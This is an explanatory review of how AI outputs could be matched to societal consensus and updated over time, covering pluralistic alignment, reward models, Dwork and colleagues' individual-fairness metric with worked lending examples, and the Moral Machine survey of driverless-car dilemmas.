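# Matching AI Outputs to Societal Consensus and Updating Them as It Changes

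## What would it mean for an AI system to match societal consensus?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. People's intentions and values differ, which raises the question of whose to follow. One answer is that an AI system's outputs should match what society broadly agrees on, and should change when that agreement changes. A developer who accepted this answer would judge a chatbot's reply about assisted dying, a program's ranking of housing applicants and a driverless car's choice between two dangerous manoeuvres by whether the society living with these outputs would broadly accept them.

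For an AI system, matching societal consensus would have three parts: a target (what society agrees on), an approximation (outputs close to that target) and an update (outputs that change when the target changes). The idea has no single author, and two groups have each written about it for one kind of system. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, working on programs that classify people, looked to society for a similarity metric, a measure of how alike two people are for a given decision. Edmond Awad and colleagues used a website named the Moral Machine to ask the public whom a driverless car should spare.

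### Target, approximation and update

A societal consensus is a judgement that a large share of a society accepts. Before building a system to match one, a developer has to specify how large a share, which society, and what kind of judgement. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values, which are abstract goals such as equality; norms, which are expectations in a particular setting, such as disclosing your sources; and morals, which are judgements of right and wrong, such as that lying is wrong. A population can agree almost unanimously on equality and still split evenly on a hiring quota, so the consensus a developer finds depends on how abstract the question is.

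Researchers often don't specify what an AI system should align to. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 alignment papers from the main archive of computational linguistics. Their annotators labeled the alignment target using titles and abstracts, and the most common label was "underspecified". The papers frequently left the relevant population vague as well. The review covers one archive, so it may not describe what companies do.

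The approximation part is easiest to state for a question with a fixed list of answers. The opinion distribution is then the share of a population that gives each answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) has a formula for one way of being close to it:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the population someone has chosen to represent. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the proportion of people in $g$ who do. Researchers have to estimate the right side from a sample, so the target is uncertain, and a system that matches a survey perfectly may still not match the population.

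*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a thought experiment to illustrate why AI systems need updating as consensus changes. It imagines that the Dartmouth Summer Research Project, the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, had succeeded in building AI, that the participants had aligned it to their own values, and that people had then used it as widely as they now use large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Freedman argues that people today would regard that system's values as repressive, and that its continued use would hold later generations to the moral consensus of 1956, a danger known as value lock-in.

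The imagined system has two faults: its values come from a small group of researchers, and they never change. A careful national survey in 1956 would have fixed the first fault but not the second, so updating has to be a separate requirement. Korinek and Balwit (2022) reach the same conclusion from economics in *Aligned with Whom?*. They imagine a perfect altruist who runs an AI system only to carry out society's preferences, and point out that once those preferences change, the altruist becomes a dictator.

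Much of the example's force comes from the reader's confidence that opinion has improved since 1956, but a system that follows opinion would also follow it if it got worse. Freedman's own updating method adapts to changes in values after they happen, whether or not they are improvements, and does not try to forecast moral progress. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) stress in *The Social Contract for AI* that a society's values vary with geography as well as over time, so a system that fits one country's values may not fit another's, even at launch.

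### Society-in-the-loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) is an early general statement of the idea. Engineers already had the notion of a human in the loop, an operator who watches an automated process, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm if it goes wrong. Rahwan thought this was adequate when everybody shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and everyone on board wants to land safely.

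Having a human in the loop is less adequate for an algorithm that steers millions of cars or filters the news for millions of readers, because people disagree about the goal itself. Society has to settle trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and decide who gains and who loses. For example, if driverless cars make roads safer, society has to decide how to divide the added safety between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan summarized society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, the philosophical idea that authority is legitimate because the governed consent to it.

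In practice, this requires ways for the public to state what it expects, a procedure for negotiating between conflicting expectations, and continued monitoring of what the algorithm does. For the negotiation, Rahwan points to voting theory and contract theory without choosing between them. He expects this process to be slow, more like public feedback on legislation than an operator's reaction to each decision, so standards would be revised periodically.

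### What the target replaces

The most obvious alternative to matching societal consensus is doing what the person using or running the system wants. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment, and contrast it with social alignment, which takes into account the effects on everyone the system touches. Their example is a developer whose recommendation model maximises time spent on a social network, and who keeps running it after discovering that it also polarises the public. The model is directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but socially misaligned because of its effect on the public.

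The two targets overlap more than this suggests, since a society may agree that people should make their own choices. Korinek and Balwit give the example of designing a new product, where society might broadly accept that operators decide for themselves. A consensus-matching assistant would presumably follow its user's wishes on many matters, within limits set by the consensus.

Expert judgement is a second alternative to societal consensus. Walter Lippmann, the American journalist, held that public opinion cannot determine policy because nobody can be informed about every question, and even a medical expert is a lay person on monetary policy. Rahwan accepts much of this argument and proposes that experts supply facts, such as the benefits of exercise, while the public shapes the values used to judge the experts' performance.

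The division is clear for exercise but less clear for the acceptable level of risk from a medicine, where the size of the risk is a finding and its acceptability is a judgement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem in its definition of a correct answer. It counts an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it, but it gives no rule for cases where evidence and agreement conflict.

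Another option is to build in the true moral theory, or the one the developers take to be true. A developer convinced that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare could try to make a system act accordingly. Rawls (1987) gives the classic argument against founding shared institutions on such a theory in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. Citizens of a free society hold conflicting religious and philosophical doctrines, and Rawls thought they always would. He argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep everyone agreed on a single doctrine. Public justification therefore has to start from premises that other people already accept or can accept.

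That claim is about what citizens can share, and it leaves open whether one of the doctrines is true. It also concerns a constitution. A company's chatbot is not the state, and a user who dislikes its morals can often use another, so the argument applies best to AI systems that people cannot easily avoid.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper on public opinion in Germany and the United States, describes another version of the moral target. On this view, generative AI should help people picture the world as it should be, even if that means shifting outputs away from accurate data that reflect past discrimination. The paper raises the worry of who decides what the world should look like. Supporters of consensus-matching can reply that the public does, but this rules out any output based on moral views the public has not yet adopted.

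### How much agreement, and among whom

"Society agrees" can mean several things. The weakest is that a majority, more than half of the population, agrees. A supermajority is a larger share, such as two thirds or nine tenths. Agreement across groups requires each major group in the society to accept the judgement, however large the overall majority. Rawls's overlapping consensus requires people with opposing doctrines to endorse the same political principles on moral grounds.

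Writers differ on how much agreement counts as consensus. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), who study how individual consent adds up to collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, think the right threshold depends on the application, with 90% approval fitting some settings and 40% enough in others. Korinek and Balwit start with universal agreement and then relax it. Society may agree that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A socially aligned system must then rank A above the other two, but it has no social ranking of B and C to follow. Relaxing the standard to near-universal agreement adds rankings the system must respect, so "save lives" counts despite a few dissenters. Larger groups generally agree on fewer rankings, so a system aligned with a nation has fewer to respect than one aligned with a club.

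In a hypothetical society made up of two groups, the larger has two thirds of the population. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group accept some judgement, overall agreement is 70% (two thirds of 95% plus one third of 20%).

| Standard | What it requires | Result in the 70% case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of everyone | Met |
| Two-thirds supermajority | At least 66.7% of everyone | Met, narrowly |
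| 90% supermajority | At least 90% of everyone | Not met |
| Agreement across groups | A majority within each group | Not met: 80% of the smaller group do not accept the view |
| Overlapping consensus | Opposing doctrines each endorse it on moral grounds | Not met, if the groups follow opposing doctrines |

The total would also be 70% if 70% of each group accepted the judgement, although the two societies look quite different morally. Dong and colleagues make the general point that an approval score is the same whether the disapproval is mild and scattered or comes from a cohesive minority. In the two-group case, nearly nine in ten dissenters belong to the smaller group.

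They also prove why a threshold cannot detect this split. If a rule judges each option separately from the others, ignores who the voters are, treats two options alike when every voter values them equally, and never drops an option because it has gained a supporter, then it must be a fixed threshold. Any rule that detects the split must lack at least one of these properties.

The rule they propose for protecting minorities gives up the first. A coalition can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer the same large share of the alternatives to it. The larger the coalition, the smaller that share needs to be. The dissenters in the smaller group make up about 27% of the population, so they would have to agree in ranking more than 73% of the options above the one they want to block, or at least eight out of ten. They cannot block the majority's view if they merely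 find it mediocre. An ordinary poll that records only "agree" or "disagree" does not collect the rankings this rule needs.

Requiring agreement across groups means someone has to decide how to define them. If people are grouped by their answers, the 30% who reject the judgement form a group in which nobody accepts it, so the standard becomes unanimity. Avoiding this requires grouping people by something else, such as region, religion or language. The result can depend on which is used, since a judgement can have a majority in every region but lack one in a particular faith.

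Unlike the other senses of consensus, Rawls's cannot be established by any percentage. He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on self-interest or group interest and lasts only while circumstances favour it. Suppose 80% of the smaller group now accepted the judgement, but only in exchange for something else. Overall agreement would be 90%, and every row of the table except the last would be met, but Rawls would still consider this a truce. His consensus also concerns only the justice of a society's basic political and economic institutions. Most of what people ask an AI system lies well outside that, so applying his term to chatbot answers stretches it.

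### What a system could do with divided opinion

A developer who has chosen a population and has a trustworthy distribution of its opinions must still decide what the AI system should output. Suppose someone in the two-group society asks a chatbot the question on which 70% take one side.

An AI system could give the majority answer every time. Its replies would be short and predictable, but people in the minority would always get an answer most of them reject. The wording also matters. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes a model that drafts statements a divided group can accept, warns that people might present such a statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority. "Most people here think so, and one large group does not" is more honest than giving only the majority view.

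An AI system could answer in proportion to opinion. If 70% of people hold a view, it would give that view in about 70 of every 100 conversations. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism, and the formula quoted earlier expresses it. It suits a model that stands in for a population, such as when researchers test a survey before sending it to real respondents. It is an odd way to give advice, because a person who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the minority view and no sign that the answer was chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a proportional system gives harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

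An AI system could instead lay out the range of reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest finding the window by surveying people, clustering the replies into candidate answers, and polling again to see which candidates have a minimum level of support. Both views in the two-group society would pass. The risk is false balance, where a fringe position gets the same weight as a near-universal one. Reporting how much support each view has would reduce that risk.

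Requiring a minimum level of support raises the threshold problem again. If the smaller group were 5% of the population instead of a third, and 80% of its members still dissented, the dissenters in that group would make up only about 4% of the population. A 5% cut-off might then remove their view from the answer altogether.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe a steerable model, which adopts whatever perspective someone specifies, such as that of the smaller group. Because the person steering the model chooses the perspective, this is closer to following the user's wishes than to following consensus.

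### Preference training and reward models

Most developers never explicitly choose among these options, because the standard training method determines the choice. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people pairs of the model's outputs, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones.

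People cannot rate every output, so the developers also train a reward model on those choices. It is a second model that takes an output and returns a score for how much people would prefer it. Freedman gives the usual assumption that links scores to choices, in which people choose noisily and err more often when two options are close. With $R(i)$ for the score of output $i$, and the noise set to its standard value, the probability that someone picks $i$ over $j$ is

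$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R(i)}}{e^{R(i)} + e^{R(j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In the two-group society, if everyone compares the two answers and the developers pool the choices, 70% favour the majority's answer, and the best-fitting scores put it about 0.85 points ahead. The scores don't record that the disagreement ran along group lines, and the formula treats the 30% as if they had chosen by mistake. Training then pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring answer. Unless the developers limit this, the model drifts towards giving the majority answer nearly always, although opinion is split 70 to 30.

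Sorensen and colleagues likewise write that current methods fit models to an "average" preference and treat human variation as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions on behalf of organisations, suggests that such training may encode a consensus value system. If so, the consensus is among the people who compared the outputs and reflects their preferences at the time. Whether it is also society's consensus depends on how closely those people resemble the society, and the scores do not change until a developer collects new comparisons.

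## How did Dwork and colleagues build society's judgement into a classifier?

Banks, colleges and advertisers use classifiers, programs that sort people into outcomes such as "accept" and "reject". In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that these programs should treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. They also proposed a role for society in deciding who is similar. The paper covers only classifiers and does not address what a chatbot should answer.

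### A public measure of who is alike

Dwork and colleagues started from a newspaper report about a credit card company that used a tracking network to estimate website visitors' income and shopping habits, then chose which cards to show them. This practice could steer members of a minority towards worse offers. Deleting race from the data would not prevent that, because months of online activity can reveal race.

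Ignoring group membership can also produce bad choices. Suppose one community steers its most talented students into engineering, while the rest of the population steers its own into finance. A recruiter who looks for economics graduates in both groups will miss the first community's most talented students. Dwork and colleagues therefore wanted a classifier to work from explicit knowledge of who resembles whom, which is the "awareness" in the title.

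Dwork and colleagues put society's judgement into a similarity metric. The metric assigns any two people a number, which in the basic version runs from 0 (the classifier must treat them identically) to 1 (there is no limit on how differently it may treat them). Each task needs its own metric, since two people can be similar as borrowers but different as candidates for a nursing job.

Ideally the metric captures the truth about who is similar, such as which borrowers are equally likely to repay. Where that truth is unavailable, Dwork and colleagues say the metric may reflect the best approximation society agrees on. Citing Rawls, they want it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Agreement in their scheme is therefore mostly a substitute for a fact that nobody can observe. If consensus were the target in its own right, there might be no further fact for society to get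 wrong. They don't specify how large a share of society has to agree, which leaves open whether a majority is enough or a stricter form of consensus is needed.

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric, or that a civil rights organisation would propose it. The business doing the classifying, which they call the vendor, would not choose the metric, because their scheme does not rely on trusting the vendor. The vendor can still pursue its own commercial aims. For example, one advertiser may look for people with poor credit and another for people with good credit, both using the same metric.

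### The condition and the linear program

The fairness rule becomes a formal condition:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y \in V$$

Here $V$ is the set of people to classify, and $x$ and $y$ are any two of them. The classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and $Mx$ is the set of probabilities for $x$. $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are, and $d$ is the similarity metric. Under this rule, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, the outputs for two people can't be further apart than the people are.

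The classifier has to use probabilities because a strict yes-or-no rule always has a cut-off, and two nearly identical people on either side of it would get opposite results. With probabilities, treatment can change gradually from one person to the next.

One choice for $D$ is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the two probabilities of acceptance. If $x$ has a 90% chance of a loan and $y$ has 70%, then $D$ is 0.2, and the classifier is fair to this pair only if the metric puts them at least 0.2 apart.

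Many classifiers meet the condition. Giving everybody the same probabilities always does, whatever the metric. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues bring in a loss function $L(x, a)$, the cost to the vendor when person $x$ gets outcome $a$. The best classifier is the one with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition:

$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Mx}\, L(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

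This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the limits are linear in the unknowns, which here are the probabilities. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, and a limit such as "the gap is at most 0.1" can be written as two linear limits, one for each direction of the gap. Standard algorithms solve linear programs efficiently, and the size of this one grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes.

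### A lender with two applicants

Imagine a lender with two applicants, $x$ and $y$. Turning away $x$, a reliable borrower, costs the lender 2 in lost profit. Lending to $y$, a poor risk, costs it 1. With $p_x$ and $p_y$ for their chances of acceptance, the expected loss is

$$2(1 - p_x) + p_y$$

Without a fairness condition the lender would accept $x$, refuse $y$ and lose nothing. Suppose the agreed metric puts the two applicants 0.1 apart, so their chances of acceptance can differ by at most 0.1. The lender wants $p_y$ as low as possible, so it sets $p_y = p_x - 0.1$. The loss becomes $2(1 - p_x) + p_x - 0.1$, or $1.9 - p_x$, which is smallest when $p_x = 1$ and $p_y = 0.9$, giving a loss of 0.9. The lender could refuse $y$ more often only by refusing $x$ more often too, which would add twice as much to the loss as refusing $y$ would remove.

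Suppose society later decides that the two applicants are less alike than it had thought, and revises the distance to 0.4. The lender changes that one number in the program and solves it again. The same steps give a loss of $1.6 - p_x$, so the optimum is $p_x = 1$ and $p_y = 0.6$. Applicant $y$'s probability has fallen by 30 percentage points, although nothing about $y$ has changed.

The metric limits the gap between the two applicants but not the level of either. A second lender might lose 3, rather than 1, by lending to $y$. At distance 0.1, with $p_y = p_x - 0.1$, its loss is $1.7 + p_x$, so it lowers both chances until $y$'s reaches zero, at $p_x = 0.1$ and $p_y = 0$.

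| Agreed distance | Lender that loses 1 on $y$ | Lender that loses 3 on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $p_x = 1$, $p_y = 0.9$ | $p_x = 0.1$, $p_y = 0$ |
| 0.4 | $p_x = 1$, $p_y = 0.6$ | $p_x = 0.4$, $p_y = 0$ |

Both lenders obey the same metric, although one accepts nearly everybody and the other nearly nobody. The revision hurts $y$ at one lender and helps $x$ at the other. Agreeing on who is alike therefore determines much less about lending than agreeing on who should get a loan. A society that thought reliable borrowers deserved credit would need a further rule to that effect.

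The metric also limits how much acceptance rates can differ between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between two groups equals the average distance between partners after matching the groups' members as closely as possible. If that average is 0.3, a classifier that meets the condition can still accept one group at a rate 30 percentage points higher than the other.

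Some people will think such a distance reflects unequal opportunity. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a society could adjust the metric to bring the strongest members of a disadvantaged group closer to the strongest members of the other group. They compare this to college admissions offices adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores. The mathematics doesn't depend on the distances being true, so it works equally well with an adjusted metric.

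### Where would the metric come from?

The main objection to this approach is that no agreed metric exists. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They answered in part that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college places, and that these should be public. But society might not endorse these metrics. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, point out that credit scores might encode past discrimination.

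The objection is partly practical, because 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs and no panel will rate them all. It is also political, because panel members may disagree about the pairs they do rate. Most of the work since 2011 has been on the practical problem.

#### Asking a human arbiter

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes getting the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similarity without defining it. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so Ilvento mostly asks the arbiter an easier question, whether person $a$ is closer to $b$ or to $c$.

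The method picks one person as a reference point, $r$. Answers to the easy question are enough to put everybody else in order of distance from $r$. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people in this order, and people who fall between two nearly equal distances share a label. For 1,000 people, the method takes very roughly 10,000 easy questions and far fewer hard ones.

The distance between any two people $x$ and $y$ is then estimated as

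$$|d(r, x) - d(r, y)|$$

If the reference person $r$ is 0.30 from $x$ and 0.35 from $y$, the estimated distance between $x$ and $y$ is 0.05. The true distance could be larger but can't be smaller, because going from $r$ to $y$ by way of $x$ can't be shorter than going directly. Underestimates are safe for fairness. If the true distance in the lending example is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the lender has to give $y$ a 95% chance, which also satisfies the true metric but is stricter than it requires.

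The estimate can be far too low, though. Two people who are both 0.3 from the reference person get an estimated distance of zero, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento reduces this error by using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair.

#### Sampling comparisons

Kim and colleagues ask a panel to rate a small random sample of pairs, and make no assumption about the form of the metric. They show that no method of this kind can guarantee fairness to every pair, since almost all pairs go unrated. They settle for a guarantee about averages, which they call metric multifairness. For each set $S$ of pairs in a large collection, the average gap in scores can't exceed the average distance by more than a small allowance $\tau$:

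$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim S}\,|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim S}\,d(x, x') + \tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for $x$, between −1 and 1. The choice of sets matters. Suppose one racial group has better credit than another on average. If the collection compares only the two groups as wholes, the average distance is large, so a lender could treat unqualified members of the better-off group better than qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore want the collection to include every subgroup that can be picked out by a simple computation, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicants. The number of ratings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the collection can be very large as long as no set is too rare.

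An individual applicant gets weaker protection than under the original condition. If a set of pairs has an average distance of 0.02 and the allowance is 0.02, the guarantee implies that at least 80% of the pairs have scores within 0.2 of each other. The rest could include two nearly identical people with very different scores.

#### Eliciting judgements of fairness

Researchers can also ask people directly about fairness. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Gillen and colleagues used an arbiter who can tell which of a classifier's decisions are unfair, and Jung and colleagues asked whether one person should be treated better than another. According to *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), the answers in the Jung study become limits on how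 a classifier treats those pairs, so the method needs no fairness metric. The COMPAS study did try to recover a metric, by collecting people's judgements of predictions that defendants would reoffend and testing several learning algorithms on them.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) sets out an experiment on the narrower question of which facts about people a metric should use, focusing on the tools that American courts use to predict reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a similarity function rates as very alike but who received very different risk scores, and judge whether the outcomes are fair. If the function measures similarity correctly, they should find the gap unfair. If a function that includes race does significantly worse on this test than one that leaves out all the disputed features, the experimenters would conclude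 that race doesn't belong in the metric. This puts public judgement into the metric directly, although crowdworkers may not resemble the public.

Olson and colleagues also use Ilvento's easy question, whether $a$ is closer to $b$ or to $c$, but they allow for wrong answers. Ilvento's main method needs correct answers, though a variant lets the arbiter call close cases a tie. Olson and colleagues assume that people err at random, and more often when the two distances are nearly equal. Reward models rest on the same assumption about people's choices between outputs. Their algorithm also assumes that the metric is a weighted combination of people's recorded features, and it finds the weights.

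Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. Classifiers trained to be fair under the learned metric were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences below 1%. But they generated the "true" metric at random and simulated all the answers by computer. The experiments also used half of all possible questions, which meant more than 800,000 answers for the 120 people in the synthetic data. They don't show how well the method would work with the few thousand answers that a real panel might give.

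#### When people disagree

None of these methods creates agreement among people who disagree. Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything. For small disagreements, she suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives, so the arbiter who sees the most similarity prevails. If one arbiter puts the two loan applicants 0.1 apart and another 0.4, the lender has to use 0.1.

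When arbiters strongly disagree, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the case, and she sees an advantage in having them argue about a specific pair of people instead of a general principle. If they disagree because society lacks a consensus, she thinks a fair procedure may be preferable to a rule about outcomes. She leaves the choice of arbiters, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them, to philosophy and policy. This is a large omission if the metric is meant to represent society, because a different panel could produce a different metric.

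Letting each community set its own standard for its own members avoids some of the disagreement, but it leaves a serious gap. Shah (2026) notes in *Elicited Adaptation* that such standards permit a classifier to give everybody in one community a score of zero and everybody in another a score of one, because members of the same community are still scored equally. Preventing this requires a standard that covers both communities, and so some agreement between them.

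Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, accepts that the metric needs something like Rawls's process of social revision. Without it, the definition is circular because it relies on a distinction between similarities that matter and those that don't. He still warns designers against leaving these decisions to society alone, and wants them to have some notion of fairness of their own. This seems right where society's view of who is alike is prejudiced, but it gives back to designers some of the discretion that Dwork and colleagues wanted to take away from vendors.

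### What happens when the metric changes

In the lending example, the distance rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The lender may then act differently but doesn't have to, since a gap of 0.1 is still within the new limit. If the limit instead fell from 0.4 to 0.1, a lender with $p_x = 1$ and $p_y = 0.6$ would be breaking the rule and would have to change those values.

Shah measures this asymmetry by how far scores have to move, at worst, when a standard changes. For two people and these same limits, that distance is 0.15 when the standard tightens and zero when it loosens. The lender could comply by moving both applicants 0.15 towards each other, to $p_x = 0.85$ and $p_y = 0.75$. It would prefer to solve its linear program again, which gives $p_x = 1$ and $p_y = 0.9$. That moves $y$ by 0.3, but the lender's loss is 0.9 instead of 1.05. The new metric alone doesn't determine which update the lender makes,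 so "updating the system" can mean either the smallest correction or a new optimum.

The lender's incentives are also one-sided. Loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts its loss from 0.9 to 0.6, and tightening the limit raises the loss again. So the lender has a reason to point out when society starts to see larger differences between people, and a reason to keep quiet when society starts to see smaller ones. This supports Dwork and colleagues' preference for a metric set by an outside party.

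Updating also requires larger changes to scores when the new standard is uncertain. Shah gives an example with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, under a standard that allows neighbours to differ by 1/3. The community has tightened the limit to 1/6 for some neighbours, but the developer doesn't yet know whether this applies to the middle pair or the two outer pairs. The developer could comply with either possibility alone without moving any score by more than 1/12. To comply with both, and with the old standard as well, the developer has to move at least one score by 1/4, three times as far. Asking people more questions before changing the scores can reduce how far they have to move.

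Dwork and colleagues allow for revision, but they give no method for detecting when society's view has changed. Their linear program takes the metric as given. When they discuss questioning an expert panel, they ask how many answers are needed to approximate one fixed, unknown metric, which they call the right one.

The later methods mostly share this limit. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter doesn't change her mind while answering. To revise the result as attitudes shift, she suggests building a separate metric from each arbiter's answers, combining the metrics, and replacing older ones with metrics based on newer judgements. An update then needs fewer new answers because the remaining ones stay usable, but somebody still has to decide when to ask again.

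Until then, an out-of-date metric can make an unfair system look fair. Dwork and colleagues point out that their condition can also be used to certify a classifier that somebody else has built. Suppose society now sees the two applicants as 0.1 apart, but the regulator still has 0.4 on file. An auditor who checked the lender at $p_x = 1$ and $p_y = 0.6$ would pass it, because the gap of 0.4 is exactly what the old metric allows.

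## What did Awad and colleagues learn from the Moral Machine?

Dwork and colleagues took society's judgement as given and worked out how a classifier should use it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) took the earlier step of asking what the public thinks, on one narrow question. *The Moral Machine experiment* reported what visitors to a website thought a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whatever it does. They didn't program a car or propose a way to update one as opinion changed.

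Awad and colleagues asked the public partly for practical reasons. Even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should handle such cases, citizens who disagreed could refuse to buy the cars or share the road with them.

### The website and its dilemmas

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it. Each dilemma showed the car staying on course in one picture and swerving in another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

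The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six described the potential victims: humans or pets, more or fewer of them, young or old, male or female, fit or large, and high or low social status. The other three were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare a group.

Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Two dilemmas focused on each of the six factors about the victims, and the remaining one was entirely random. The program set the other three factors at random in every dilemma. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover.

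In every scenario, the car could identify everyone and predict who would die, both with certainty. Awad and colleagues accepted that this was technologically unrealistic, but said they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable.

### Separating one factor from the others

To estimate the influence of each factor, the team used conjoint analysis, a method for working out what drives people's choices between options that differ in several ways at once. For age, the quantity they calculated was

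$$\Delta P = \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

with both probabilities averaged over all the other factors. Its technical name is the average marginal component effect. A value of zero would mean that age made no difference on average.

The random assignment matters because people respond to several things at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visitors spare the young group 90% of the time when only the young are crossing legally, and 60% of the time when only the old are. If the two cases are equally common, visitors spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%, so the effect of age is 0.5. If the website had shown the young crossing legally in 80% of the dilemmas, the figures would be 84% and 16%, and the effect would look like 0.68, partly because visitors prefer to spare people who obey the law.

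The effect measures choices, not the share of people who hold a view. An effect of 0.5 could arise because three quarters of visitors always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, or because every visitor spares the young in three dilemmas out of four. The average is the same in both cases, but they differ greatly for anyone looking for a societal consensus.

### The strongest preferences

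Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas that set young against old, since one group dies in each dilemma. They moderately preferred sparing people who were crossing legally. They also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and people of higher status over people of lower status. They weakly preferred sparing pedestrians and staying on course.

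Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared a criminal less often than a dog.

Nearly half a million visitors filled in an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none divided visitors into groups that leaned in opposite directions. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, although women did so more strongly. Groups defined in these ways therefore came close to agreement, at least among people who visited the site.

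### Three clusters of countries

Countries differed more than demographic groups did. The team described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine effects, and rescaled each effect to show how far the country was from the average country. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters.

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
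- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and some territories with a history of French rule.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians and people obeying the law were about equally strong across the clusters.

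Because of the rescaling, a country with a low score on age may still favour the young, just less than most countries do. Many of the differences are therefore about how much weight a factor should have. These weights matter to a manufacturer because they determine what a car does when factors conflict, such as when the younger person is the one crossing illegally.

Some of the differences between countries correlated with features of their societies. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group. People in more collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. People in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

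### Who answered, and whether reweighting helps

Visitors chose to come to the website, often because someone had shared a link. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

They checked whether this imbalance mattered in the United States by using post-stratification, which gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The weights made the American sample match a large government survey on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for passengers versus pedestrians.

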